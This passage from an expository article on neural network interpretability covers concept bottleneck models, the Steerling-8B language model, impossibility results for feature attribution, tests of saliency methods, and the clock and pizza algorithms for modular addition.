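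The networks must also make predictions for data they were not trained on. Researchers therefore train them on one half of the data, apply the formula to the other half, swap the halves and average the results. Ahrens and colleagues simulated a related estimator, with decision trees in place of networks, in a case where the true effect was zero. Without splitting the data, the average estimate was 0.37, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in all 1,000 runs. With splitting, the average was −0.02, and about 96 per cent of the intervals contained zero.

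This division of labour makes much of the analysis checkable, because anyone can test the predictions on new data and the formula fits on one line. But the answer has a causal meaning only if X includes everything that influences both pay and speed, which no one can confirm from the data alone. The networks must also be accurate enough. In the MTurk example, Ahrens and colleagues found that reasonable choices of learning method gave answers different enough to change the economic conclusion. The result explains the labour market, but not why a network predicted a particular price or time.

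### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model bases each decision on concepts that people have named, so those concepts explain the decision. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace the design to 2020 and summarise it as x → c → y. One part of the network turns the input x into values for the concepts c, and another part computes the answer y from those values alone. Training needs correct labels for the concepts as well as for the answers.

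A network might score a chest X-ray for urgent treatment as 2 × "fluid in the lungs" + "enlarged heart". If it estimates these concepts at 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 2.0. A doctor who sees no fluid can set the first value to 0, and the score drops to 0.2. Feature attribution would mark pixels on the scan, but the doctor would not learn from it what the network had identified there.

The values can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose that when there is fluid, the first value is 0.8 for scans from one hospital and 0.9 for scans from another. Both values mean there is fluid, but the scores differ by 0.2, so the decision depends on the hospital even though the hospital is not one of the concepts. This is a realistic worry, as Rudin cites a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, a word that identified the type of machine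 and not the patient's condition.

One remedy is to train the second part on the correct labels instead of the first part's estimates. The label for fluid is 1 at both hospitals, so training can't encode the hospital in the decimals. However, the second part then loses any useful information that the concepts leave out, so some later designs add unnamed concepts to carry it.

Prototype networks explain their classifications with examples rather than named concepts. They classify a bird by comparing patches of its photograph with patches from training photographs, so the explanation is that this wing looks like that wing. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that several prototypes for one species often end up matching the same patch, so the explanation presents one piece of evidence as several. They attribute this to the usual training objective, which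 pushes the activations for each class towards a single point.

Jia and colleagues guarantee that the directions representing a class are perpendicular, so no two can coincide. This alone does not give each direction a meaning. If all the directions have equal weight, rotating them together leaves the class score unchanged, so directions that correspond to a wing and a beak give no better accuracy than rotated ones that don't. They therefore add penalties that encourage, but don't guarantee, small patches with little overlap. They report higher accuracy and better faithfulness than earlier interpretable networks on images of closely related categories.

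### Known steps, layers and connections

Other designers start from the computation itself. In neural algorithmic reasoning, a network learns to imitate a textbook algorithm one step at a time. To find the shortest routes from a town A, for example, the Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the distance d of every town v:

d(v) ← the smallest of d(v) and d(u) + w(u, v), over all neighbours u,

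where w(u, v) is the length of the road between u and v. Suppose the roads A–C, A–B and B–C are 5, 1 and 2 kilometres long. After one round, B is at 1 and C at 5. The second round shortens C to 3, by way of B. Training penalises the network for departing from these intermediate distances as well as from the final answer.

When a network is trained to imitate an algorithm's steps on maps, an observer can compare each step with the algorithm and see where a mistake began. The network may not follow the algorithm on maps larger than those used in training, so this needs separate tests. If the map has to come from satellite images, another network must produce it, and the algorithm does not explain how that network works.

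White-box transformers derive their layers from an objective, such as making the activations compact and sparse. Each layer performs a step that improves the objective. Even an ordinary neuron can come from such a derivation. Suppose we want to replace a number x with a number z that is close to x, not negative and preferably small, by minimising

½(x − z)² + λz.

The answer is z = ReLU(x − λ), a neuron with a bias of −λ. With λ = 0.5, an input of 2 becomes 1.5 and an input of 0.3 becomes 0. People know what each operation in such a network is for. They still don't know what the activations represent, because training sets the directions in which the network compresses its data.

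OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from 2025, instead limit the connections between neurons by forcing nearly all the weights to zero during training. If each neuron takes input from 1,000 others, tracing an output back through three layers means following up to a billion paths. With ten connections per neuron, there are at most 1,000. Researchers have isolated small circuits in these models, such as one that closes a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits are smaller than those in ordinary transformers, but the sparsity makes the models less capable. Someone also still has to work out what each circuit does.

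### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, applied concept bottlenecks to a language model, Steerling-8B, in August 2026. It has eight billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring tokens masked during training. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order.

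To build a list of concepts, the team first used language models to tag 44 million passages, then grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. They trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus of about 11 billion passages. To check the concepts, they showed people the most typical words for each of 100 concepts. People recognised a clear concept in 55 per cent of responses and found the words incoherent in 17 per cent. In blind ratings of how well a name fitted the words, the automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, while names written by people averaged 3.50.

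The concept module sits between the transformer and the final layer. It splits the transformer's last activations, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed ones, and ε is the remainder. The final layer is linear, so the score of each possible token y splits the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y,

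where W_y is the list of weights for y. One can read off exactly how much the concept "football", say, added to the score of "goal".

That exactness is cheap, because ε is defined as whatever is left over. The sum would be just as exact if k and u were random. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the split would be nearly useless if ε did most of the work, and they rely on training to prevent this:

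- The values of the named concepts must match the labels. Because a label applies to a passage and not to a token, training combines the values for individual tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once. Three tokens at 0.5 give 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.
- The unnamed part learns to reproduce what the named part leaves over.
- A penalty discourages linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts.
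- Training drops ε at random, at first 10 per cent of the time and later 30 per cent, so that the final layer can't depend on it.

Before training on instructions, the concept module accounted for 87.6 per cent of the size of the contributions to a prediction, by the team's measure. That share includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a typical answer a person could explain in words. A prediction with 1 unit from named concepts, 7.8 from unnamed ones and 1.2 from ε would score 88 per cent, as would one with 8.8 units from named concepts, none from unnamed ones and the same ε.

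Steerling also attributes its outputs to input tokens, using Integrated Gradients with the mask as the baseline. The mask is a better baseline than a list of zeros because the model was trained with it as the marker for a missing token. But training uses only whole masks and whole tokens, while Integrated Gradients adds up slopes at blends of the two. Madsen and colleagues therefore overstate the match with training when they say that the whole path from the mask to the token consists of states the model was trained on. Masking one token and running the model again would avoid this problem, and the paper itself defines input attribution this way.

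The third kind of attribution finds training passages similar to an output. Madsen and colleagues state that this does not show which passages caused the output. They hold that similarity should reflect the model's own representation, but they compare passages in the representation of a different, smaller model, using a learned mapping from Steerling's activations. The search can help someone look for a source, but it is the weakest of the three kinds as an explanation.

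Because the concepts have known directions, one can also try to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations. After the main stage of training this often failed, especially for rarer concepts. Roughly a third never became active, however large the addition. The researchers attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions in training, so they added short training phases that included them. An automatic judge's average rating for the presence of the concept then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and for the quality of the text from 0.97 to 1.06. On the earlier version, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. Knowing exactly how a concept affects the last step evidently isn't enough to control the steps before it.

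### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computation and fitted scaling laws to the results. They conclude that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with model size.

The experiments are encouraging, but the fits are too uncertain to be conclusive. The list of concepts stays the same size, so the module takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model with ten million and only 4 per cent in Steerling. This handicaps the smallest models and makes progress with size look faster than it is. For ordinary left-to-right models, the estimated limit that the loss approaches falls when concepts are added, from 1.86 to 1.19, with a 90 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 1.6. The small models' handicap is a more likely explanation for this drop than that naming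 concepts makes very large models better at predicting text. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that the best fit predicted.

Removing ε would have sent every prediction entirely through the concept module, but the team found in one experiment that this reduced capability so much that they kept ε.

Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. Of six open models of similar size, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B scored 48.2 and 49.3, and the other four scored between 60.0 and 67.3. All six used two to 16 times as much computation as Steerling. After instruction training, on a different set of six tests, Steerling averaged 33.6, while the best three of five comparable models scored between 51.7 and 55.4. The models differ in their data and training, so the gap does not measure how much the concepts lowered Steerling's scores. Some of Steerling's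 weaknesses had other causes, such as the small amount of mathematics and code in its training data.

Nobody knows how much the strongest systems would lose by being built this way. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as Steerling. Madsen and colleagues think a frontier model of this kind is feasible, and the module's share of the parameters would certainly shrink. But a larger model might need many more concepts, and the experiments kept the list of concepts fixed.

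### What stays hidden

Leakage remains possible in Steerling. Early in training, the correct labels always replaced the model's own values for the named concepts, which protects against leakage as in the X-ray example. The researchers gradually reduced this replacement to half the time and then to never, because no labels are available when people use the model. From then on, training could again reward concept values for carrying extra information. Madsen and colleagues discuss a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculated effect of the concept would still be correct, but the concept's name would mislead the reader.

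None of the team's four interpretability measures directly tests for leakage. The closest one measures overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where a lower score is better. The score fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage of training, then rose to 2.86 after instruction training. Overlap is a different fault from leakage, but the change shows that a property built in at one stage can weaken at the next.

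The concept module also leaves the hardest part of the computation unexplained. It can show that the concept "medical advice" raised a word's score, but not how the model recognised a request for medical advice. Madsen and colleagues reply, accurately, that they guarantee answers only to specified questions and do not claim to make every neuron understandable. The other 96 per cent of Steerling's parameters lie outside the concept module, mostly in a transformer that is no easier to interpret than any other.

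## Do attributions predict what a model will do?

Most people who need an explanation have a model that wasn't designed to be readable, and they can't replace it with one like Steerling. They compute attribution scores instead and use them to guess what the model would do if an input changed. The guess can be wrong even when the scores are correct. In the max network at (2, 1), gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both give b a score of 0, although raising b from 1 to 3 changes the output. Shapley values can lead to the opposite mistake. They give b a score of 0.5, although raising b from 1 to 1.5 doesn't change the output.

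People make such guesses in serious settings. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's measure of patient survival.

### One score, opposite behaviour

Even when a model has only one input, the attribution score may not be enough to predict whether raising that input will raise or lower the output. Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) start at 0, rise with slope 2 until x = 0.75, and then fall with slope 2. Both functions equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the input's score to equal the change in output, so the score at x = 1 is 1 for both functions. But raising x slightly above 1 raises f and lowers g.

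Even a higher score would not show that the function is rising near the input. If g started at −4 and climbed more steeply to the same peak, its score at x = 1 would be 5, but g would still be falling there. Changing a function far from the input can produce any score without affecting its behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs. In the form that Bilodeau and colleagues use, linearity applies to a model that adds up a separate function of each input, and it requires each input to get the score that its own function would give it.

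Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the construction works for any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, or changing and staying constant. There are always two models that behave in these two ways and give the input the same score under every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. A rule that uses only the score must treat the two models alike. If it answers "falling" with probability p, it is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising model with probability 1 − p. Statisticians call these two probabilities the sensitivity and specificity of a test. Measured on the worst model of each kind, they satisfy

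sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

and tossing a coin already achieves 1.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its current value and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range that the question is about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a few linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions do predict their output.

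The result is that completeness and linearity don't help anyone predict a model without further knowledge of it. Sarpong and Commey misstate it as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties, but Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both of these.

The theorem concerns the worst models in a class, so ordinary models might cause fewer mistakes. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages over simple functions such as ax² − x, with a drawn from the standard normal distribution. If the input is 1 and the baseline is equally often 0.8 and −0.8, the score is 0.36a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. When a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, as it is for about 31 per cent of the functions, the score is negative although the output is rising. In their general result, the share of wrong signs is between 25 and 50 per cent, but this requires a baseline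 that averages to zero, a condition missing from the printed statement. With a single baseline of 0.8, the sign would be wrong for only 2 per cent of these functions.

### Trained networks and direct queries

Trained networks gave similar results. Bilodeau and colleagues used eight standard data sets, five of tables on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three of small images. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 examples, and moved one input at a time up and down by 10 per cent of its range. They used a rule based on the attribution score to predict whether raising the input would give a higher average output than lowering it and, in a separate task, whether the input made much difference.

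SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was much better than chance on images. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline with every input at its minimum generally worked better than one with every input at zero, which nobody could have known without checking the answers.

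Gradients have an advantage here because the tasks concern changes near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether the output responds. It also distinguishes the two functions above, which have slopes of 1 for f and −2 for g. But a gradient doesn't show how far from the input it stays accurate. In the max network, the gradient (1, 0) implies that b has no effect, which is true only until b reaches 2.

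The surest way to find out what a model does at another input is to run it there. One run at (2, 3) is enough to show that b can matter. A few runs can even support a guarantee if we know how fast the model's output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than one unit per unit of input, and we want to know whether raising an input by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its current value over at least a fifth of that range. Twenty runs at random points would miss this at most about 1 per cent of the time, and they would never raise a false alarm.

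The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of such effects, which is practical for most models. It is impossible to test every combination of changes to a whole photograph, so anyone who relies on direct queries has to decide which changes they care about.

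### Advice that has to jump

A rejected applicant wants to know what changes would reverse the decision. Researchers call such changes recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat an attribution as a direction in which to change the inputs. They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if this direction leads to a sufficient improvement whenever one is within reach. They call it robust if the direction changes continuously with the inputs, so that similar applicants get similar advice. They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can have both properties.

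The simplest example is the function x². Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Moving right works if x is at least −0.75, and moving left works if x is at most 0.75. To point the user in a direction that works, the attribution must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives the user no direction, although both directions would work. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this function, so it fails at x = 0.

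Credit decisions can have the same structure. Suppose again that approval requires an output of 3 from the max network, and consider applicants with ratings (a, b) of (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 2). The first can qualify most easily by raising a, and the second by raising b. A compromise between the two would be to raise both equally. But if applicants can move a straight-line distance of only 1.2, following this advice would take someone at (2, 2) to about (2.85, 2.85), and they would still be refused.

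Fokkema and colleagues based their practical example on van Erven's attempts to get a Dutch railway card. Their model accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. When the two are equally bright, gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients give every pixel a score of zero. Darkening the background would fix the picture, but the user can't learn that from the explanation.

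This conflict is less damaging than the problem Bilodeau and colleagues found. Counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input with the desired result, always provide recourse when it is within reach. Their advice changes abruptly only where two or more options are equally near. That may still affect many people, because everyone close to such a point has a neighbour who would get different advice. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving a set of options instead of one direction. In the credit example, the advice would be "a 3 on either rating", which is correct for both applicants.

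### Ranking inputs that move together

Another theorem concerns retraining. In lending data, income and debt-to-income ratio are usually strongly correlated, so a model can rely on either with about the same accuracy. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied rankings of such inputs by their overall importance in a model. They wanted rankings to be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that they order every pair of inputs. The completeness axiom is a different condition, about sums of scores.

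The proof is four lines long. Suppose two training runs produce equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on the debt ratio. A stable ranking must put these two features in the same order for both models, so it is wrong about one model unless it ranks them as tied, in which case it is no longer complete. The argument requires only that such pairs of models exist. A computer has checked the proof in the language Lean.

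Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. Their remedy, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds, averages the SHAP importances and reports a tie between inputs when the difference is too small to trust. It needs about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average difference in importance between two inputs and σ is how much that difference varies between runs. If σ is three times Δ, DASH needs 25 models.

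DASH works well for a scientist who wants to know which inputs carry information about loan defaults, but it can mislead a bank that uses only one of those models. If the bank's model relies heavily on income, a ranking that ties income with the debt ratio is a poor guide to what the model will do when an applicant's income changes. The ranking for the bank's own model may be correct even if retraining changes it, because the retrained model works differently. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP computes the right Shapley values for each model.

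### Tests without an answer key

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a large network, so researchers have looked for tests that work without it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set a minimum requirement for saliency maps, which display an image's pixel scores as a picture. If someone replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, its maps should change. They replaced the weights layer by layer, starting at the output. They also compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained to memorise more than 95 per cent of a set of randomly shuffled labels.

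Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of an image, passed both tests. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through each ReLU, produced almost the same maps after randomisation. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that uses no network.

The signed scores from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input lost almost all correlation with the original ones as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. But the bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the map, because both methods multiply by the input. A person looking at the map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation of a network that no longer worked.

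*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the verdict on Guided Backprop by showing that the results depend on the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had used ordinary image collections, while the 2021 paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because a method can respond to the weights and still be wrong about whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the model's output.

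Removal tests delete the highest-scoring inputs and measure the loss of accuracy. They seem closer to prediction, but they produce the unnatural images that worried Sundararajan and colleagues. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this problem is by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal images fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A network retrained on the altered images reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the information was still there.

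The ROAR test removes the highest-scoring pixels from all training and test images, then trains new networks from scratch. On three large image datasets, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better. Averaging the estimates without squaring them did worse than using a single estimate.

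Later results complicate the ranking. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing up to 70 per cent of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop or a version of SHAP did not reduce accuracy on small images. GradCAM and three other methods did identify important pixels, but simply smoothing the maps from one of these methods improved its result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirms that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps, probably because a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch.

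ROAR measures how much information the remaining pixels give a new network, whereas the engineer wants to predict what the original network will do. The original network may have relied on the removed pixels even if a new one can classify images without them. The poor results for Integrated Gradients on ROAR are therefore weaker evidence against using attributions for prediction than the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, which changed the inputs of the network under study.

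### Disagreement and bias

Many practitioners compute several attributions and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all of them accepted that the numbers would differ, but they were bothered when the top inputs, their order or their signs differed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

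The team confirmed the conflicts on four data sets with six methods and a range of models. They showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. The data scientist in the bankruptcy example would have trusted the model under one explanation and not the other, and choosing the one that makes the model look sensible would defeat the purpose of asking for an explanation.

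Some conflicts arise because the methods measure different things, as with the max network. Others come from biases in the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) tested for such biases using two language models, BERT and the more recent ModernBERT. The researchers trained both models to classify random sequences of 20 tokens, such as commas and full stops, with random labels. Since there was nothing to learn, an unbiased method should give each of the 20 positions the top score about equally often. The researchers measured how far each method departed from this on a scale from 0 to 1, combining ten training runs for each model.

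With commas and full stops, plain gradients strongly favoured certain positions, with position-bias scores of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT. Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. Averaged over the six methods, attributions for ModernBERT had less position bias than those for BERT on two of three artificial data sets and the same on the third, but they favoured particular tokens more strongly on all three. Two standard measures of faithfulness, which compare the model's output before and after removing tokens, were close to zero for every method and did not distinguish plain gradients from the others.

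The gradients behind these figures may have been correct, because a model that has learned nothing can still be very slightly more sensitive to the first token than to the rest. But that doesn't mean changing the first token will have a noticeable effect. The bias was much smaller when there was something to learn. Kamp and colleagues gave the models texts of three sentences that all described causes, in every possible order, so that no position was special. The models classified these texts almost perfectly. For ModernBERT, the bias towards certain sentence positions ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with a version of SHAP. Both models are tiny by current standards, and whether the pattern holds for much larger ones is an open question.

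Explanations can also differ because the models differ. In *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026) trained support-vector machines to recognise Alzheimer's disease or autism from brain recordings. These classifiers compare each patient with patients in the training data, and the team varied only how the distance between patients was measured. On structural brain scans, both versions scored about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they gave 95 per cent of people the same label.

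The researchers then suppressed each patch of the brain in turn and recorded how much each classifier's decision score changed. The two classifiers' rankings of the patches had a correlation of 0.78, which fell to 0.47 for the patches that best distinguished patients from healthy people. Both rankings can be right, because each came from intervening on a different classifier. A doctor who used one classifier's ranking to predict the other's response would often be wrong, even if the two were similarly accurate.

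### What people make of the scores

Even informative scores are useful only if people read them correctly. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists poorly understood popular interpretability tools and could not use them effectively to find faults. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes. For text, Kamp and colleagues cite a user study in which a highlighted word's position and type affected how important people judged it to be. People's biases can therefore add to the method's.

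Attributions can still improve decisions, as experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues show. People without machine learning expertise used LIME to pick the better of two classifiers. But choosing between classifiers is easier than predicting what one will do. To choose, it may be enough to notice that a model relies on the word "Posting", without knowing how much its output would change if the word were removed.

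People can also deliberately manipulate explanations so that a discriminatory model looks fair, according to work that Popoola and Sheppard survey.

### Questions that a score can answer

Defenders of attribution can rightly reply that the impossibility theorem allows almost any model, whereas an engineer may know more about theirs. The one-input example shows what sort of knowledge would help. Suppose the slope of a smooth function never changes by more than M per unit of x. If the input is 1, the baseline is 0 and the score is 1, the slope at the input must be at least 1 − M/2, so the output must be rising there if M is below 2. The guarantee does not cover g, whose slope drops suddenly from 2 to −2. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that limiting only how steep the function can be does not help. For a large network, though, a useful limit on how fast the slope changes may be as hard to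 establish as the prediction itself.

Changing the axioms is less promising. Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness, so the theorem does not cover their method. But with a single input, their simplest scoring rule returns the function's output. At x = 1, f and g both output 1, so they get the same score and the user still can't tell which function is falling.

The strongest reply is that critics test attribution scores for uses they were never designed for. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each depends on its own assumptions. Integrated Gradients is a reasonable way to divide the difference between two insurance premiums among the input features, but it was not meant to predict next year's premium. The gradient is the right tool for estimating the effect of small changes, and a rejected applicant needs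 a counterfactual, which shows what change would have reversed the decision. Bilodeau and colleagues largely agree, since they conclude that people should first define the task precisely and then look for a method that solves it directly.

This defence excludes the most common use of attribution. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed looked at the top five or ten inputs to find out what the model relied on. Few people would care about that if it had no bearing on what the model would do in other circumstances. On present evidence, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are useful for forming hypotheses, such as that a classifier relies on message headers, but the only safe way to confirm one is to change the input and run the model again.

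### An experiment that could settle the dispute

An experiment could measure how much attributions help people predict a model in real use, such as a bank's credit model. The researchers would fix the question in advance, for instance whether raising a given input by 1, 10 or 50 per cent of its range will raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. They would randomly assign participants to four groups, all of which would see the original inputs and output. The first group would see nothing else. The second would also see the real attribution scores, and the third would see scores computed for a copy of the model with random weights. The fourth would see the results of querying the model directly, using as much computing time as the attribution. Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, so the same computing time would allow at least as many ordinary runs of the model.

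All four groups would then predict the model's output for changes they had not seen. A simple program would make the same predictions from the same information, to separate the information in the scores from people's skill at reading them. If the real scores helped no more than scores from random weights, they would be useless for this purpose, however convincing they looked. If they helped, but less than the direct queries, an engineer with access to the model would have little reason to compute them. If they helped more than the direct queries at every size of change, the functions behind the impossibility theorem would be rare enough in practice for people to rely on the scores.

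## Does a network have one correct explanation?

Running a network on another input shows what it outputs, but not how it computes that output. Two accounts of a network's inner workings can predict the same outputs and still contradict each other.

Explanations can differ without conflicting. Exchanging a and b in the max network gives a different network with the same outputs, and each has its own correct explanation. "It returns the larger number" and "it adds ReLU(a − b) to b" are both true of the original network, at different levels of detail. Explanations conflict only when they give incompatible accounts of the same network at the same level. The two causal models proposed for the max network did conflict, but swapping one activation ruled one of them out. Larger networks may have rival explanations that pass every available test.

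### Adding on a clock face

The best-studied example is modular addition, which wraps around as hours do: three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do this and worked out the following method from their weights:

1. Place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the number of hours on the clock and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbours are.
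2. Combine the two points into the point for the sum, using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is right.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 are at 300 and 90 degrees. These add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

With one circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than some wrong answers. For 59 numbers and k = 1, it scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. The networks therefore use several circles with different values of k. With k = 3, 17 and 44, the right answer scores 3 in total and no wrong answer scores more than 1.94.

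Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A few frequencies stood out in both the weights and the activations, as the circles require. They confirmed the method by removing parts of the network's computation frequency by frequency. Their account also explained grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly gets new ones right. The circles had formed gradually before the improvement. This is unusually good evidence, and the team say in the abstract that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm.

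### The pizza

Step 2 multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which a transformer can do with attention. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a version with fixed attention, which can only average the two points. It still learned to add perfectly. The midpoint of the two points is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 12 and 1, of 6 and 7, and of 10 and 3 all lie on the line from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Each possible sum has a line like this, surrounded by two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name "pizza". The next layer doubles the angle with the help of absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for c is then

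|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor is a weakness. On the clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, and this circle can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The network needs other circles to correct such mistakes. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent with a single circle left in place and 91.4 per cent with three.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in this network, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in its scores. The clock formula, although wrong, still accounted for 75 per cent, because the two formulas differ only by the factor that depends on a − b. If nobody had thought of the pizza formula, 75 per cent might have seemed like decent support for the clock formula.

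The team then varied how much of the ordinary attention the networks kept. Networks with little attention used the pizza algorithm and those with more used the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp change in between. Some seemed to mix the two. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles.

Many models can fit the same data equally well but work differently. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin infers that with so many accurate models, at least one is probably interpretable. However, anyone explaining a model already in use has to study that particular model.

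### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that these networks differ so much. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe the clock and the pizza as versions of one procedure, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, remainders after division by small numbers can identify a larger number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in a network likewise narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on that circle, and only the right answer is in every group. The theory implies that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of p is enough. The researchers found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

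At this level of description, the clock and the pizza don't conflict, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the pure clock does not occur in practice. They start from the finding that each first-layer neuron receives approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal, this becomes

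(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ,

which depends on a and b only through the midpoint of their two points. That is the pizza. In hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were usually equal or nearly so whether attention was fixed or not. The team also downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own example networks. In both the "clock" and the "pizza", two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation in what the neurons for one circle received, and the points formed the same disc.

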